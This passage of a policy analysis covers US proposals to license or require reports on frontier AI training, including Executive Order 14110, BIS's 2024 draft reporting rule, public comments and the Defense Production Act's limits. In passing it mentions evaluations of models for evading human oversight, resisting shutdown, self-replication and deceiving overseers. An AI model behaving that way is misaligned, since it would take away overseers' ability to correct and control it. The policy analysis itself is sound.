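| Romney, Reed, Moran and King, April 2024 | Developer, before release | More than 10^26 operations, plus broad capability or a sensitive field | Left open | Safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | Left to later legislation |
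| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Nobody in advance, but the office may block a release | Same, and accessible to US users | New office in Commerce | Federal evaluation, red-teaming, cybersecurity; owners report large data centres | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

### Licensing a cluster, a training run or a release

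These proposals differ most in the stage at which an official can refuse permission. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes separate licences for training runs above 10^25 operations, for data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 operations per second, and for applications. The data-centre threshold is very low, at about 100 H100s, compared with about 100,000 for the Senate bill's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

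An agency that licenses clusters can act before the operator switches the machines on. Its inspectors can count the chips, check physical and network security, and ask who will rent the capacity. But there is no model to examine yet, and the owner may not know what customers will train, or whether the machines will spend the following year running chatbots instead. Still, a large data centre is hard to hide and its owner wants to keep using it, so the threat of losing the licence gives the owner a reason to comply long after the first inspection.

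An agency that licenses training runs makes its decision before training starts, when the developer has a definite plan. It can ask how many operations the developer intends to use, what data will go in, how smaller versions behaved and what would make the developer stop. If the licence includes checkpoints, as Microsoft suggested, officials can also examine a partly trained model. Such a licence can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but officials have to predict what the model will be able to do. Microsoft admitted that larger models had shown abilities that it and others had not foreseen and could not observe at a smaller scale, and that it had sometimes discovered a model's limits only after a controlled release.

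At release, an agency can test the model instead of relying on a prediction, so it has much better evidence for a refusal. But by then the developer already holds the weights, which thieves can steal and its own staff can use. The Senate bill defined deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so internal use alone would not have triggered the review. The bill also required a covered model to be accessible to American users. Because a model still in training has no users, a developer could have argued that the red-teaming duties did not yet apply. They were plainly meant to apply, since the bill's definition of a developer included anyone who takes steps to begin a training run.

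The difference matters a good deal for a company with several sites. The bill counted "physically co-located machines" as one data centre. Suppose a developer owns five distant sites with 40,000 H100s each. Together they have a peak of about 2 × 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, twice the threshold, but each site has only 4 × 10^19 and the owner would have reported none of them. (An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the bill did not say which to count. Even on the faster figure each site stays below the line.)

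One of these sites could nevertheless train a covered model. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 40,000 H100s pass 10^26 operations in about 72 days. A training-run licence or a release review would cover that developer, because both would depend on the total operations used to train a model, wherever they took place. A cluster rule could cover the developer only by adding together all the chips under common ownership, or by setting the threshold so low that it also covered many data centres not used to train such models.

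Spreading a single training run across distant sites slows it down, because the chips must constantly exchange results over long connections. A developer that wants to train five different models can avoid this delay by training each one at a separate site.

### The case for acting on hardware

A licence for a cluster gives the government little information about the model, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for starting there. It argues that compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because of its physical properties. Large numbers of chips need buildings, electricity and cooling, which an outsider can detect. A supplier can deny somebody a chip, while a published algorithm is available to everyone. Chips and operations can also be counted. The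 supply chain is concentrated too, with very few companies able to design the most advanced chips, manufacture them or build the necessary machinery.

In their account, a government can use these properties to find out who can train the largest models, direct compute towards projects that benefit the public, or enforce rules by withholding compute from those who break them. Licensing relies mainly on this kind of enforcement.

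The paper warned that naive or poorly scoped controls could damage privacy and the economy and concentrate power, including in the hands of whoever runs the controls. It said some of the policies it discussed were ready for trials, while others still needed basic research. It predicted that controls on compute would become less reliable as chips and algorithms improved, because developers would need less hardware for the same result, and it acknowledged that a small specialised model could also be dangerous. It did not argue for licensing every large cluster, and its recommended safeguards included exempting small-scale and non-AI computing and reviewing the controls regularly.

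Officials can detect and count chips, but they would still need another basis for deciding which owners to refuse. The forum post *The AI regulator's toolbox* suggests a more modest use of this information, a register of the largest chip owners compiled from declarations by chip makers and cloud companies. The Senate bill's duty on data-centre owners would have produced a rough version of this register, with the gap for smaller sites described above.

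### Incumbents, open models and foreign rivals

Many people suspected that licences would protect the companies asking for them. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* warned that Microsoft's plan could shield established companies from competition, and noted that Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on governance. Microsoft had also offered to help governments define the threshold and the licence conditions, and it stood to sell capacity in the licensed data centres.

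Supporters replied that a high threshold would not affect small companies. Altman told the senators that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the most capable models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals on extinction risk from AI, defends outright limits on compute on the same grounds, predicting that they would affect very few systems.

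That answer works well for a start-up that adapts existing models, but less well for a well-funded newcomer about to cross the threshold for the first time. Compliance staff cost little compared with the chips for such a run, but a delayed or refused licence could ruin a company with a single product, while Microsoft would survive it. The Senate bill acknowledged this problem only in its preamble, which stated that new requirements should not bar new entrants. It gave them no exemption or faster procedure.

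Developers of open models publish the weights, which anyone can then download, alter and run. The Senate bill treated publication as deployment, so the office could have blocked it. Microsoft's conditions would have been harsher in practice, because the company wanted powerful models to run in licensed data centres with continuous monitoring. Nobody can monitor copies on strangers' computers, so a regulator that applied those conditions strictly would have ended open release above the threshold.

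Defenders of licensing could say that most open models would fall below the threshold. A better reply is the set of graded licences in the April 2024 framework, which would let a developer publish a low-risk model openly but offer a riskier one only to vetted customers. An open developer would still have to pay for the whole training run before learning whether it may publish. But the case for review before release is strongest for open models, because published weights cannot be recalled the way a company can withdraw a faulty online service.

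The Senate bill's timetable offers the easiest way to judge the objection about competitiveness. A review could take 90 days. A developer that was refused could request another review of up to 90 days, then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to decide. Including the time allowed for notifying the developer, a disputed release could wait more than nine months, by which time a model has usually lost its lead. Meanwhile, a foreign competitor could sell to the rest of the world.

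Within the United States, the bill would have burdened American and foreign developers more equally than critics of domestic regulation tend to assume. Its definition depended on whether Americans could use a model, not on who made it, so a Chinese developer offering a sufficiently large model to American users would have faced the same evaluation. This would not have helped American companies in foreign markets, where their losses would have depended on how often the office used its discretion under the bill to open a review.

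### Whether size is evidence of danger

A threshold of 10^26 operations assumes that models of that size are dangerous enough to justify interference, and in 2023 the evidence for this was thin. Microsoft reported that independent testers had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and resist being shut down, and had concluded that neither had it. The company was therefore asking for licences to guard against abilities that the best of the tested models lacked. The newsletter Understanding AI judged in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* that Altman's plan was not ready. *The AI regulator's toolbox* favours regulating compute but calls it a rough proxy for capability, and capability a rough proxy for risk.

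Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that it is needed only to select models for testing, as in the Senate bill. A developer whose training run exceeded 10^26 operations would have had to run the evaluation, but the office could have forbidden a release only after assessing the results. A poorly chosen threshold would then waste some testing on harmless models and miss some small dangerous ones, which is a real but tolerable problem.

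The reply is much weaker for licences required earlier in the process, because an official who refuses permission for a cluster or a training run has no finished model to test and must rely on the planned size, the developer's precautions and a forecast. Someone who fears theft of the weights or accidents inside the laboratory may accept the risk of a wrong decision, because a review at release comes too late to prevent either. But they would still have to explain why this developer should stop and a slightly smaller one should not, and they could not do so by pointing to compute alone.

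At the 2023 hearing, Montgomery proposed regulating uses instead, which avoids the problem of size. This approach suits a bank's lending software or a police force's face recognition, where a known organisation uses the system for a known purpose. It does little against a person who asks a general-purpose model for advice on making a pathogen, because nobody applies for approval of that use. The developer is the only party that an agency can easily find before such misuse occurs.

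A reporting requirement avoids most of these difficulties, because officials do not have to prove that a training run is dangerous, and harmless runs are not delayed. President Biden had already chosen this lighter approach by executive order in October 2023, more than a year before the Senate bill appeared.

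## The 2023 reporting order and the rule drafted to carry it out

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required AI developers to report information but did not restrict training. Its cloud provisions concerned foreign customers, while section 4.2(a) covered American companies that train models for their own use. Section 4.2(b) set the two thresholds that later proposals borrowed: 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster.

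### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require two sets of reports under the Defense Production Act (DPA). It was directed at the Secretary rather than the companies, so developers did not have to report until Commerce required them to.

A company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intention to develop one, would have to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It would also have to report who owned and who held the model's weights, how it guarded them, the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done to meet safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for such tests. Until it did, companies had to include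 the results of any tests they had run on these dangers: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Cluster owners had less to report. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Unless they were also developing a covered model, the order did not require owners to report what they or their customers did with the machines.

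The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally without human labels, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that refused dangerous requests still counted if it had the underlying ability.

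No company can be sure before a training run that the finished model will fit that description. Section 4.2(b) therefore told the Secretary to set technical conditions, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to:

- any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations;
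- any model that learned mainly from biological sequence data and whose training took more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second and links between its machines faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

The order gave no reasons for these figures. The first figure was evidently meant for future models, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote almost a year later that all or virtually all models in use still fell below it. Meeting either the model test or the cluster test was enough to trigger domestic reporting, whereas the order's cloud provisions required both.

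The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, was a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small model trained on DNA or protein sequences might still help somebody design a pathogen. One hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed pass it in about 29 days. A university laboratory or a small biotechnology company can rent that many, so this was the only interim test that could easily have covered organisations outside the largest technology companies.

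### The survey of January 2024

According to a tracker of the order by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Commerce first issued a mandatory survey through BIS on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, and Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) summarises her remarks slightly differently, saying that companies had to report how much computing power they used, who owned the data they fed to the model, and what safety testing they did. The order mentions ownership of the weights, not of the data.

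Three days later the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the reporting requirement as complete for both models and large clusters, but Stanford HAI rated both parts as in progress. Raimondo had not mentioned clusters, and as of mid-2024 the tracker recorded that Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply. BIS later described the recipients only as companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

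The best clues to what the survey asked come from a trade association's complaints about it. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), SIIA, which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, asked BIS to revise its questions on general performance benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations as the science improved. It also objected to a focus on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and said that outside evaluators are not normally in a position to judge whether a model is suitable for release. The survey apparently covered all of these subjects.

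Almost nothing about the answers is public. Section 705 of the DPA bars the government from publishing them unless the President finds that secrecy would harm the national defence, and BIS described no findings when it published its draft rule in September. The public record therefore does not show whether any company reported a dangerous result, or whether BIS did anything with the replies.

Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before companies released them. But Boak (2024) also reported, in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that companies had agreed only on categories of tests and did not yet have to meet a common standard. Two developers could therefore both report testing for biological risks after doing very different work.

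### The draft rule of September 2024

Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that under BIS's existing survey regulations, nobody had to respond until BIS sent out a survey. But the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so BIS proposed adding automatic reporting to those regulations in a new section 702.7. BIS published the draft in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and allowed 30 days for comments. The rule never took effect, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final version.

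BIS presented the rule as a study of the defence industry. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, it argued, and would need more capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. It might then decide to stimulate the development of a particular kind of model or invest in defences against one. (Whether section 705 allowed regular reports for this purpose was a matter of dispute.)

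The rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they lived, organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. Universities and non-profit organisations counted too. A company in Texas would have had to report a cluster that its own branch ran in Malaysia. A company formed under Irish law could apparently have owned a cluster in Texas without reporting it, because the definition covered foreign individuals in the United States but not foreign companies.

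Conducting any AI model training run that used more than 10^26 operations triggered the duty. So did acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. BIS said it would deal with biological models, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, in a separate survey.

The draft raised the order's networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s without giving a reason. Large H100 clusters commonly use 400 Gbit/s links, so the higher figure would probably have kept them covered while excluding big data centres with slower general-purpose networks. The draft also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. Fast links only had to connect them "transitively", meaning that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of such links joins them through other machines. An owner with 40,000 H100s at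 each of several sites might therefore have had to report them as one cluster if the connections between sites were fast enough. But the draft still used the term "data center networking", so the owner could have argued that long-distance lines did not count.

BIS also clarified how to count operations. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and the draft counted each such step as two operations. It measured a cluster's peak speed "without sparsity", which excludes the doubled speeds that chip makers sometimes advertise. Chips reach those speeds only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros they can skip.

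One change may have been accidental. The order counted all the operations used to train a model, while the draft counted the operations in "any AI model training run". If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the model would pass 10^26 under the order. It would pass under the draft only if the two stages formed a single run. The draft's definition of training included both stages but did not make clear whether they were one run.

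### The reporting timetable

A covered company would have emailed a notice to BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing all activities above the thresholds that it planned for the following six months. According to the preamble, the reports would also cover activities during the quarter just ended, though the regulation's instructions on the notice's content mentioned only planned activities.

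BIS would then have sent the company questions about its training plans and security, its model weights, its red-team results, and other information about safety or national security. The company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it, and another 14 each time BIS rejected a correction. It would have had seven days to answer requests for clarification, unless BIS gave it longer.

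The duty to report would have continued after the reported activity ended. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this each quarter. After seven consecutive confirmations, it could have stopped until it again had something to report.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The low end fits BIS's statement that the model threshold was above virtually everything in use, though it is odd given that BIS had already surveyed the industry. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all respondents combined. For 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two working weeks of one employee's time per quarter.

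### A cluster of 100,000 chips

At the H100's speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the number of chips at the cluster threshold is

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5, or 100,000 chips.

Working at full speed, these chips would pass the model threshold after

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

At a more realistic 40 per cent utilisation, the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Any cluster large enough to require reporting could therefore train a reportable model in about a month.

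These figures are rounded. The H100's specified speed is slightly below 10^15, so an owner would need about 101,000 chips to exceed the threshold. Like the later Senate bill, the draft did not specify which number format to use when measuring speed. If speed were measured on 8-bit numbers, about 50,000 chips would be enough.

Suppose the rule had been in force, and a company in Texas had decided in March to switch on such a cluster on 1 August and start a 29-day training run on 1 September. For the table, suppose also that BIS sends its questions on the day it receives each notice.

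| Date | What happens | What the company files |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | The cluster and the run both fall within the next six months | A notice of both plans |
| 15 May | The 30 days for answers end | Training plans, security measures, arrangements for the weights |
| 15 July | Both plans are still ahead | A second notice, then answers to any new questions by mid-August |
| 1 August | The company switches on the cluster | Nothing |
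| September | The run passes 10^26 operations | Nothing |
| 15 October | The company has a finished model | A notice of the past quarter's activity, as the preamble describes, and of plans up to 15 April |
| Mid-November | The 30 days for answers end | Results of any red-team tests on the finished model |
| 15 January and the next six quarterly dates | The company starts nothing new above the thresholds | A confirmation each time |

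BIS would have learned of the cluster three and a half months before the company turned it on, which is far more than it learns about a domestic purchase under export law. But the company could have released the model in early October without breaking the rule, and BIS would have received the test results some six weeks later. The timetable fell short of what Buchanan had promised in January.

### What the draft left to the developer

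The draft rule would not have let BIS stop a training run or delay a release. It did not require any particular test or set a safety standard that models had to meet. Companies would have had to report their results in "relevant AI red-team testing", but a company that had done little testing would have had little to report.

A company that wilfully ignored BIS's questions would have risked the DPA's penalties, a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The rule would have imposed no consequence for truthfully reporting alarming results, so the government would have had to find another power to act on them or persuade the company to hold back.

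METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) found that the draft was weaker than the order even on testing. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. It pointed out that the order's list of dangers, from biological weapons to self-replication, appeared in BIS's explanation but not in the binding text, which also omitted the order's reference to NIST's guidance. By then NIST had published draft guidance on the misuse of such models, and METR wanted the rule to cite it. METR also pointed out a wording mistake in the requirement that companies describe measures taken "to improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model helps to build a biological weapon, a model that performs better is more dangerous.

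BIS could have made up for much of this through its questions, since the regulation allowed it to ask about more than the listed topics. It might also have had to ask about clusters this way. The order required companies to report the location and total computing power of their clusters, but none of the four topics in the draft mentioned them. MIRI (2024) asked BIS to add a fifth topic that did.

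The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but warned that reporting does not guarantee responsible conduct. The group wanted Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, and argued that only mandatory safety measures or clearer liability would change companies' incentives. The group was right about the draft's limits, though Congress could still have used the reports to judge whether such measures were needed.

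The draft also relied on companies to report on themselves. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment for the Future of Life Institute, proposed several ways to check their reports. Developers would submit the raw data from red-team tests, including results they had set aside as anomalies, and anonymous profiles of the testers' expertise and conflicts of interest. Employees could report concerns to BIS in confidence. Chip makers would report large domestic sales, cloud companies would identify large domestic customers, and BIS would combine the information in a register of chips. BIS could then have noticed a cluster whose owner had failed to report it. But the register would have been a much larger undertaking than the draft rule, and would have extended to American buyers the kind of checks that BIS had proposed only for foreign customers.

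### How often to report

Industry groups mostly accepted that BIS would collect the information but objected to reporting every quarter. SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked for reports once or twice a year. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked for annual reports.

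All three said that 333 hours per company was too low, but none offered its own figure. The Chamber explained that each report would need work from lawyers and from the people who run the computers, build the models, conduct the tests and forecast customers' demand. BIS may well have underestimated the hours, but even ten times as many would cost very little compared with 100,000 H100s, which cost billions of dollars. The Center for AI Policy made the same comparison and agreed that the burden was small. SIIA's concern for start-ups is less convincing at these thresholds, since few start-ups own clusters of that size.

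The trade groups had a better point about repeated reporting. They asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it had already reported and was simply continuing to run. CCIA suggested a short statement that nothing had changed. The preamble included a similar promise, but the regulation allowed a short form only for companies with no applicable activities, and it left unclear whether continuing to run an old cluster counted as an applicable activity.

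Other commenters worried that quarterly notices would come too late. A developer that already owned the cluster described above could decide on 16 April to begin a run and finish it by mid-May. Its April notice would have been truthful when sent, but BIS would not have heard of the run until 15 July. MIRI thought a quarterly schedule generally appropriate but wanted companies to report such changes of plan promptly, for example within a business week. It said developers might otherwise have a reason to start risky runs just after a reporting date. Chaudhry proposed a one-week deadline for reporting unexpected dangerous abilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also called for extra reports when developers made sudden breakthroughs.

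The request for a notice every six months, covering plans for the next six, was reasonable, provided companies also had to report changes of plan promptly. Such notices would cover the whole year without overlap. Annual notices with the same six-month horizon would have left half the year without advance warning, and a company could have trained and released several models in that time.

### Keeping the reports secret

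BIS proposed to receive notices at an ordinary email address, although it called the information in them extremely sensitive. Both industry and safety groups criticised this choice. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email gives no protection once an intruder controls the inbox. METR suggested that BIS publish an encryption key so that only authorised staff could read the messages. The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform.

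BIS would have held descriptions of how every major American developer protected its model weights, which would have been very useful to a foreign intelligence service. SIIA and CCIA therefore wanted BIS to collect no more than it needed. Both groups and the Chamber also asked it to clarify or guarantee that the reports would be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. The DPA's confidentiality clause already offered considerable protection against publication, but it did not protect the reports from theft.

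Too much secrecy would have defeated the purpose of reporting by keeping biological and cyber test results from agencies better able than BIS to judge them. MIRI proposed different levels of confidentiality. Details of security measures and unpublished training methods would have had the strictest protection, while test results could have gone to the government's AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. IAPS suggested that BIS might become a clearing house, sorting safety information and passing it to the bodies that needed it. The draft said little about levels of confidentiality or sharing information with other bodies.

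### Where to set the threshold

The sharpest criticism of the compute threshold came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, argued that some models trained with a great deal of compute pose little threat, while a more efficient model could be far more dangerous. She wanted reporting to depend on a model's performance, as in NIST's draft guidance. But performance can be tested only once a model exists, so a performance threshold could not easily have given BIS the six months' notice of a training run that it was seeking.

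Omaar also objected that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could report on the possession and security of the weights. This is a problem for a model that many volunteers have modified, but less so for the original training run of 10^26 operations, because somebody has to pay for the chips.

SIIA and CCIA accepted a compute threshold but wanted companies to count compute the same way. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations removes one source of disagreement, but an estimate based on the model's design may still differ from one based on chip-hours. Both associations recommended the method that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had published after the January survey.

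The commenters who favoured compute as a measure expected the 10^26 threshold to change. The Center for AI Policy supported it as an interim figure. MIRI called training compute imperfect but the best measure available, and expected BIS might have to lower the threshold because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, without having to report it. BIS, by contrast, had predicted that more companies would cross the threshold as the technology spread, and said that updated thresholds might limit how many had to report. The order would have allowed the threshold to move in either direction, but the draft rule gave no test for deciding which.

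## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The January 2024 survey and the draft rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure military supplies. The Biden administration interpreted the Act's power to study the defence industry as allowing it to ask AI developers what they were training and what their safety tests had found. That interpretation is more convincing for some of the questions than for others, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

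### What the Act lets a President do

Title I of the Act lets the President make a company accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders when he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the government used priority contracts to obtain food, bottled water and prefabricated housing.

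Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand production of something the national defence needs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of this support for oil refineries. In July 2025 the rare-earth miner MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock under Title III, although the Act does not expressly mention buying shares.

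The AI reports depended on section 705, one of the general provisions in Title VII. The section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the President demand information, reports and sworn testimony from any person, and inspect their records and premises, "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this authority includes "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support the national defence. The President must issue regulations requiring officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and to confirm that no responsible agency already has adequate data.

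All these powers serve the "national defense", which the Act defines broadly to cover "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical-infrastructure assistance to foreign countries, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". In 1994 and 2003, Congress extended the definition to certain emergency preparations and to the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises administrations of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under an ever-expanding definition. Grabow objects to subsidies, but section 705 relies on the same definition, so each addition also widens what the government may study.

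### How BIS connected AI to defence supply

A 2012 executive order and a further delegation within the Commerce Department had given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the President's power under section 705. In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS began with the Act's purpose of keeping American industry ready to supply the national defence, and added that the Act treats that industry's international competitiveness as part of its readiness. If defence manufacturers need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive, then these models are components of military equipment, much like special alloys, and the government may study the companies that make them.

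BIS gave a separate reason for each kind of information it wanted.

| What BIS wanted to know | Why | What the government might do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies were building such models, planned to, or had the hardware | Defence manufacturers will need a supply of models | Stimulate development, or support particular kinds of model |
| How developers trained and tested models for reliability | An unreliable model in military equipment could injure or kill people | Decide how far defence manufacturers can use a model |
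| How developers protected models from cyberattack | An enemy could disable or manipulate a model | Choose models secure enough for essential products |
| What red-team tests showed about weapons, hacking and self-replication | Adversaries may use such models against the United States | Invest in defences, and ensure adequate safeguards against theft and misuse |

Any careful buyer of an important component would ask about its availability, reliability and security. The weapons tests are harder to explain this way, because a radar manufacturer has no commercial reason to care whether the model in its product could also help a terrorist grow a pathogen. BIS made the connection by arguing that the government must prepare the defence industry for enemies who use these models. It quoted only the first sentence of the Act's definition, although the second, which mentions protecting critical infrastructure,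 would have directly supported the questions about hacking.

### A survey or continuing supervision

A developer resisting the rule could have started with the word "studies", which suggests an inquiry with a limited subject and an end. The notice's description of ordinary BIS surveys supports this argument. In these surveys, an office in the Defense Department, NASA or another agency asks BIS to assess an industry. BIS then asks companies about employment, supply chains, finances, production, research and similar matters, sometimes adding a few questions specific to that industry. The requesting office uses the results to compare companies' performance and detect when the country is losing manufacturing capacity.

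A later survey fits the pattern. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on how qualification rules, costs and delays were holding back the use of 3D printing in defence production. The AI notice, by contrast, mentions no request from a military office. It set out a quarterly duty, with no end date, for a handful of companies to answer questions, many of them about safety.

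The text of section 705 answers much of this objection. Congress authorised the President to require "reports" and record-keeping by regulation, which is a natural way to impose a continuing duty. The 2003 sentence states that the power "includes" industry studies, so they are an example of the power and not its limit. BIS had also long asked about research, technology and export controls in its surveys. Repeating such questions every quarter in a fast-changing industry would have been unusual, but it is hard to find words in the Act that prohibit it.

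The requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance would have been harder for BIS to meet. BIS's list of topics ended with any other information about the safety and reliability of models, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", so it excluded very little. The January 2024 survey was easier to defend on this point because BIS had sent selected companies a fixed set of questions.

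BIS also took a procedural risk by planning to collect the AI reports under the Office of Management and Budget approval it already held for its industrial surveys. It thought the extra work for companies did not require it to revise the burden estimates behind that approval. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a questionnaire that lacks a valid approval number. If a court had decided that the existing approval did not cover the AI reports, companies could have declined to file them without penalty until BIS obtained a new one.

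### Supply and restraint

Another objection is that Congress wrote the Act to get things made, whereas people usually collect safety reports to find out whether someone should stop making something. The Act's history supports this objection. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group, says the original law contained seven authorities, including powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and real-estate loans. Congress let those four expire in 1953 and kept Titles I, III and VII. A President might stretch Title I to divert scarce chips from one company to another, but nothing in the surviving titles plainly allows him to forbid the training or release of a model.

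Section 705 covers information needed to enforce or administer the Act. So although BIS's rule only demanded information and restrained nobody, the answers had to help the government do something the Act allows. Questions about which models existed and how reliable they were easily meet this requirement, because the government could have used the answers to decide what to buy or subsidise.

There is also a reasonable case for the questions about biological weapons. Presidents Trump and Biden both used the Act to obtain medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its definition of national defence includes "stockpiling". If a developer had reported that its model gave testers real help in making a particular pathogen, the government could have used Title III to expand production of a vaccine or treatment for it. The same reasoning applies to software flaws, since the government could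 have supported companies that make defensive tools.

BIS also wrote that the information would help ensure adequate safeguards against theft and misuse, but the Act gives the government no obvious power to impose safeguards on a private developer. If BIS wanted test results so that it could press companies to hold back dangerous models, it was collecting them for a purpose outside the Act. BIS later defended the reports as a study of military suppliers, but a challenger would have quoted the White House adviser Ben Buchanan, who had earlier described the survey as a safety programme.

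### Whether the step needed Congress

Even where a statute's words fit, a court may doubt that Congress meant to grant so large a power. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. A developer could have argued that overseeing a new general-purpose technology is a major question, and that a general power to study industry is not clear authorisation. Even the Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, had wanted Congress to supply that authorisation.

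This objection is the weakest of the three against reporting alone. The rule would have required reports from a small number of companies and would not have stopped any training run, whereas the agency in *West Virginia* had claimed the power to change how the country generated its electricity. Section 705 also expressly authorises demands for reports, so the dispute would have been about what the reports could cover. The objection would be far stronger if a President tried to license training runs under the same Act.

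### What a court would have had to decide

BIS received answers to its January 2024 survey, and its quarterly reporting rule never took effect, so developers had no continuing duty to contest. If BIS had finished the rule, a developer could have sued to block it, or refused to report and waited for the government to respond. The government could have prosecuted a wilful refusal or asked a federal district court for an injunction. Under section 706 of the Act, the court grants an injunction or other order once the President shows that someone has broken the law or is about to.

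Courts usually give agencies broad leeway to demand information. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court said that a demand is sufficient if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. Under that standard, the government would probably have won on the questions about who was building which models and how they protected them. Its right to demand test results on biological weapons and self-replication would have depended on whether the judge accepted that planning against hostile uses is part of administering the Act. The open-ended topic at the end of BIS's list was the most vulnerable to challenge, and a judge could have struck it out and left the rest in place.

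### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

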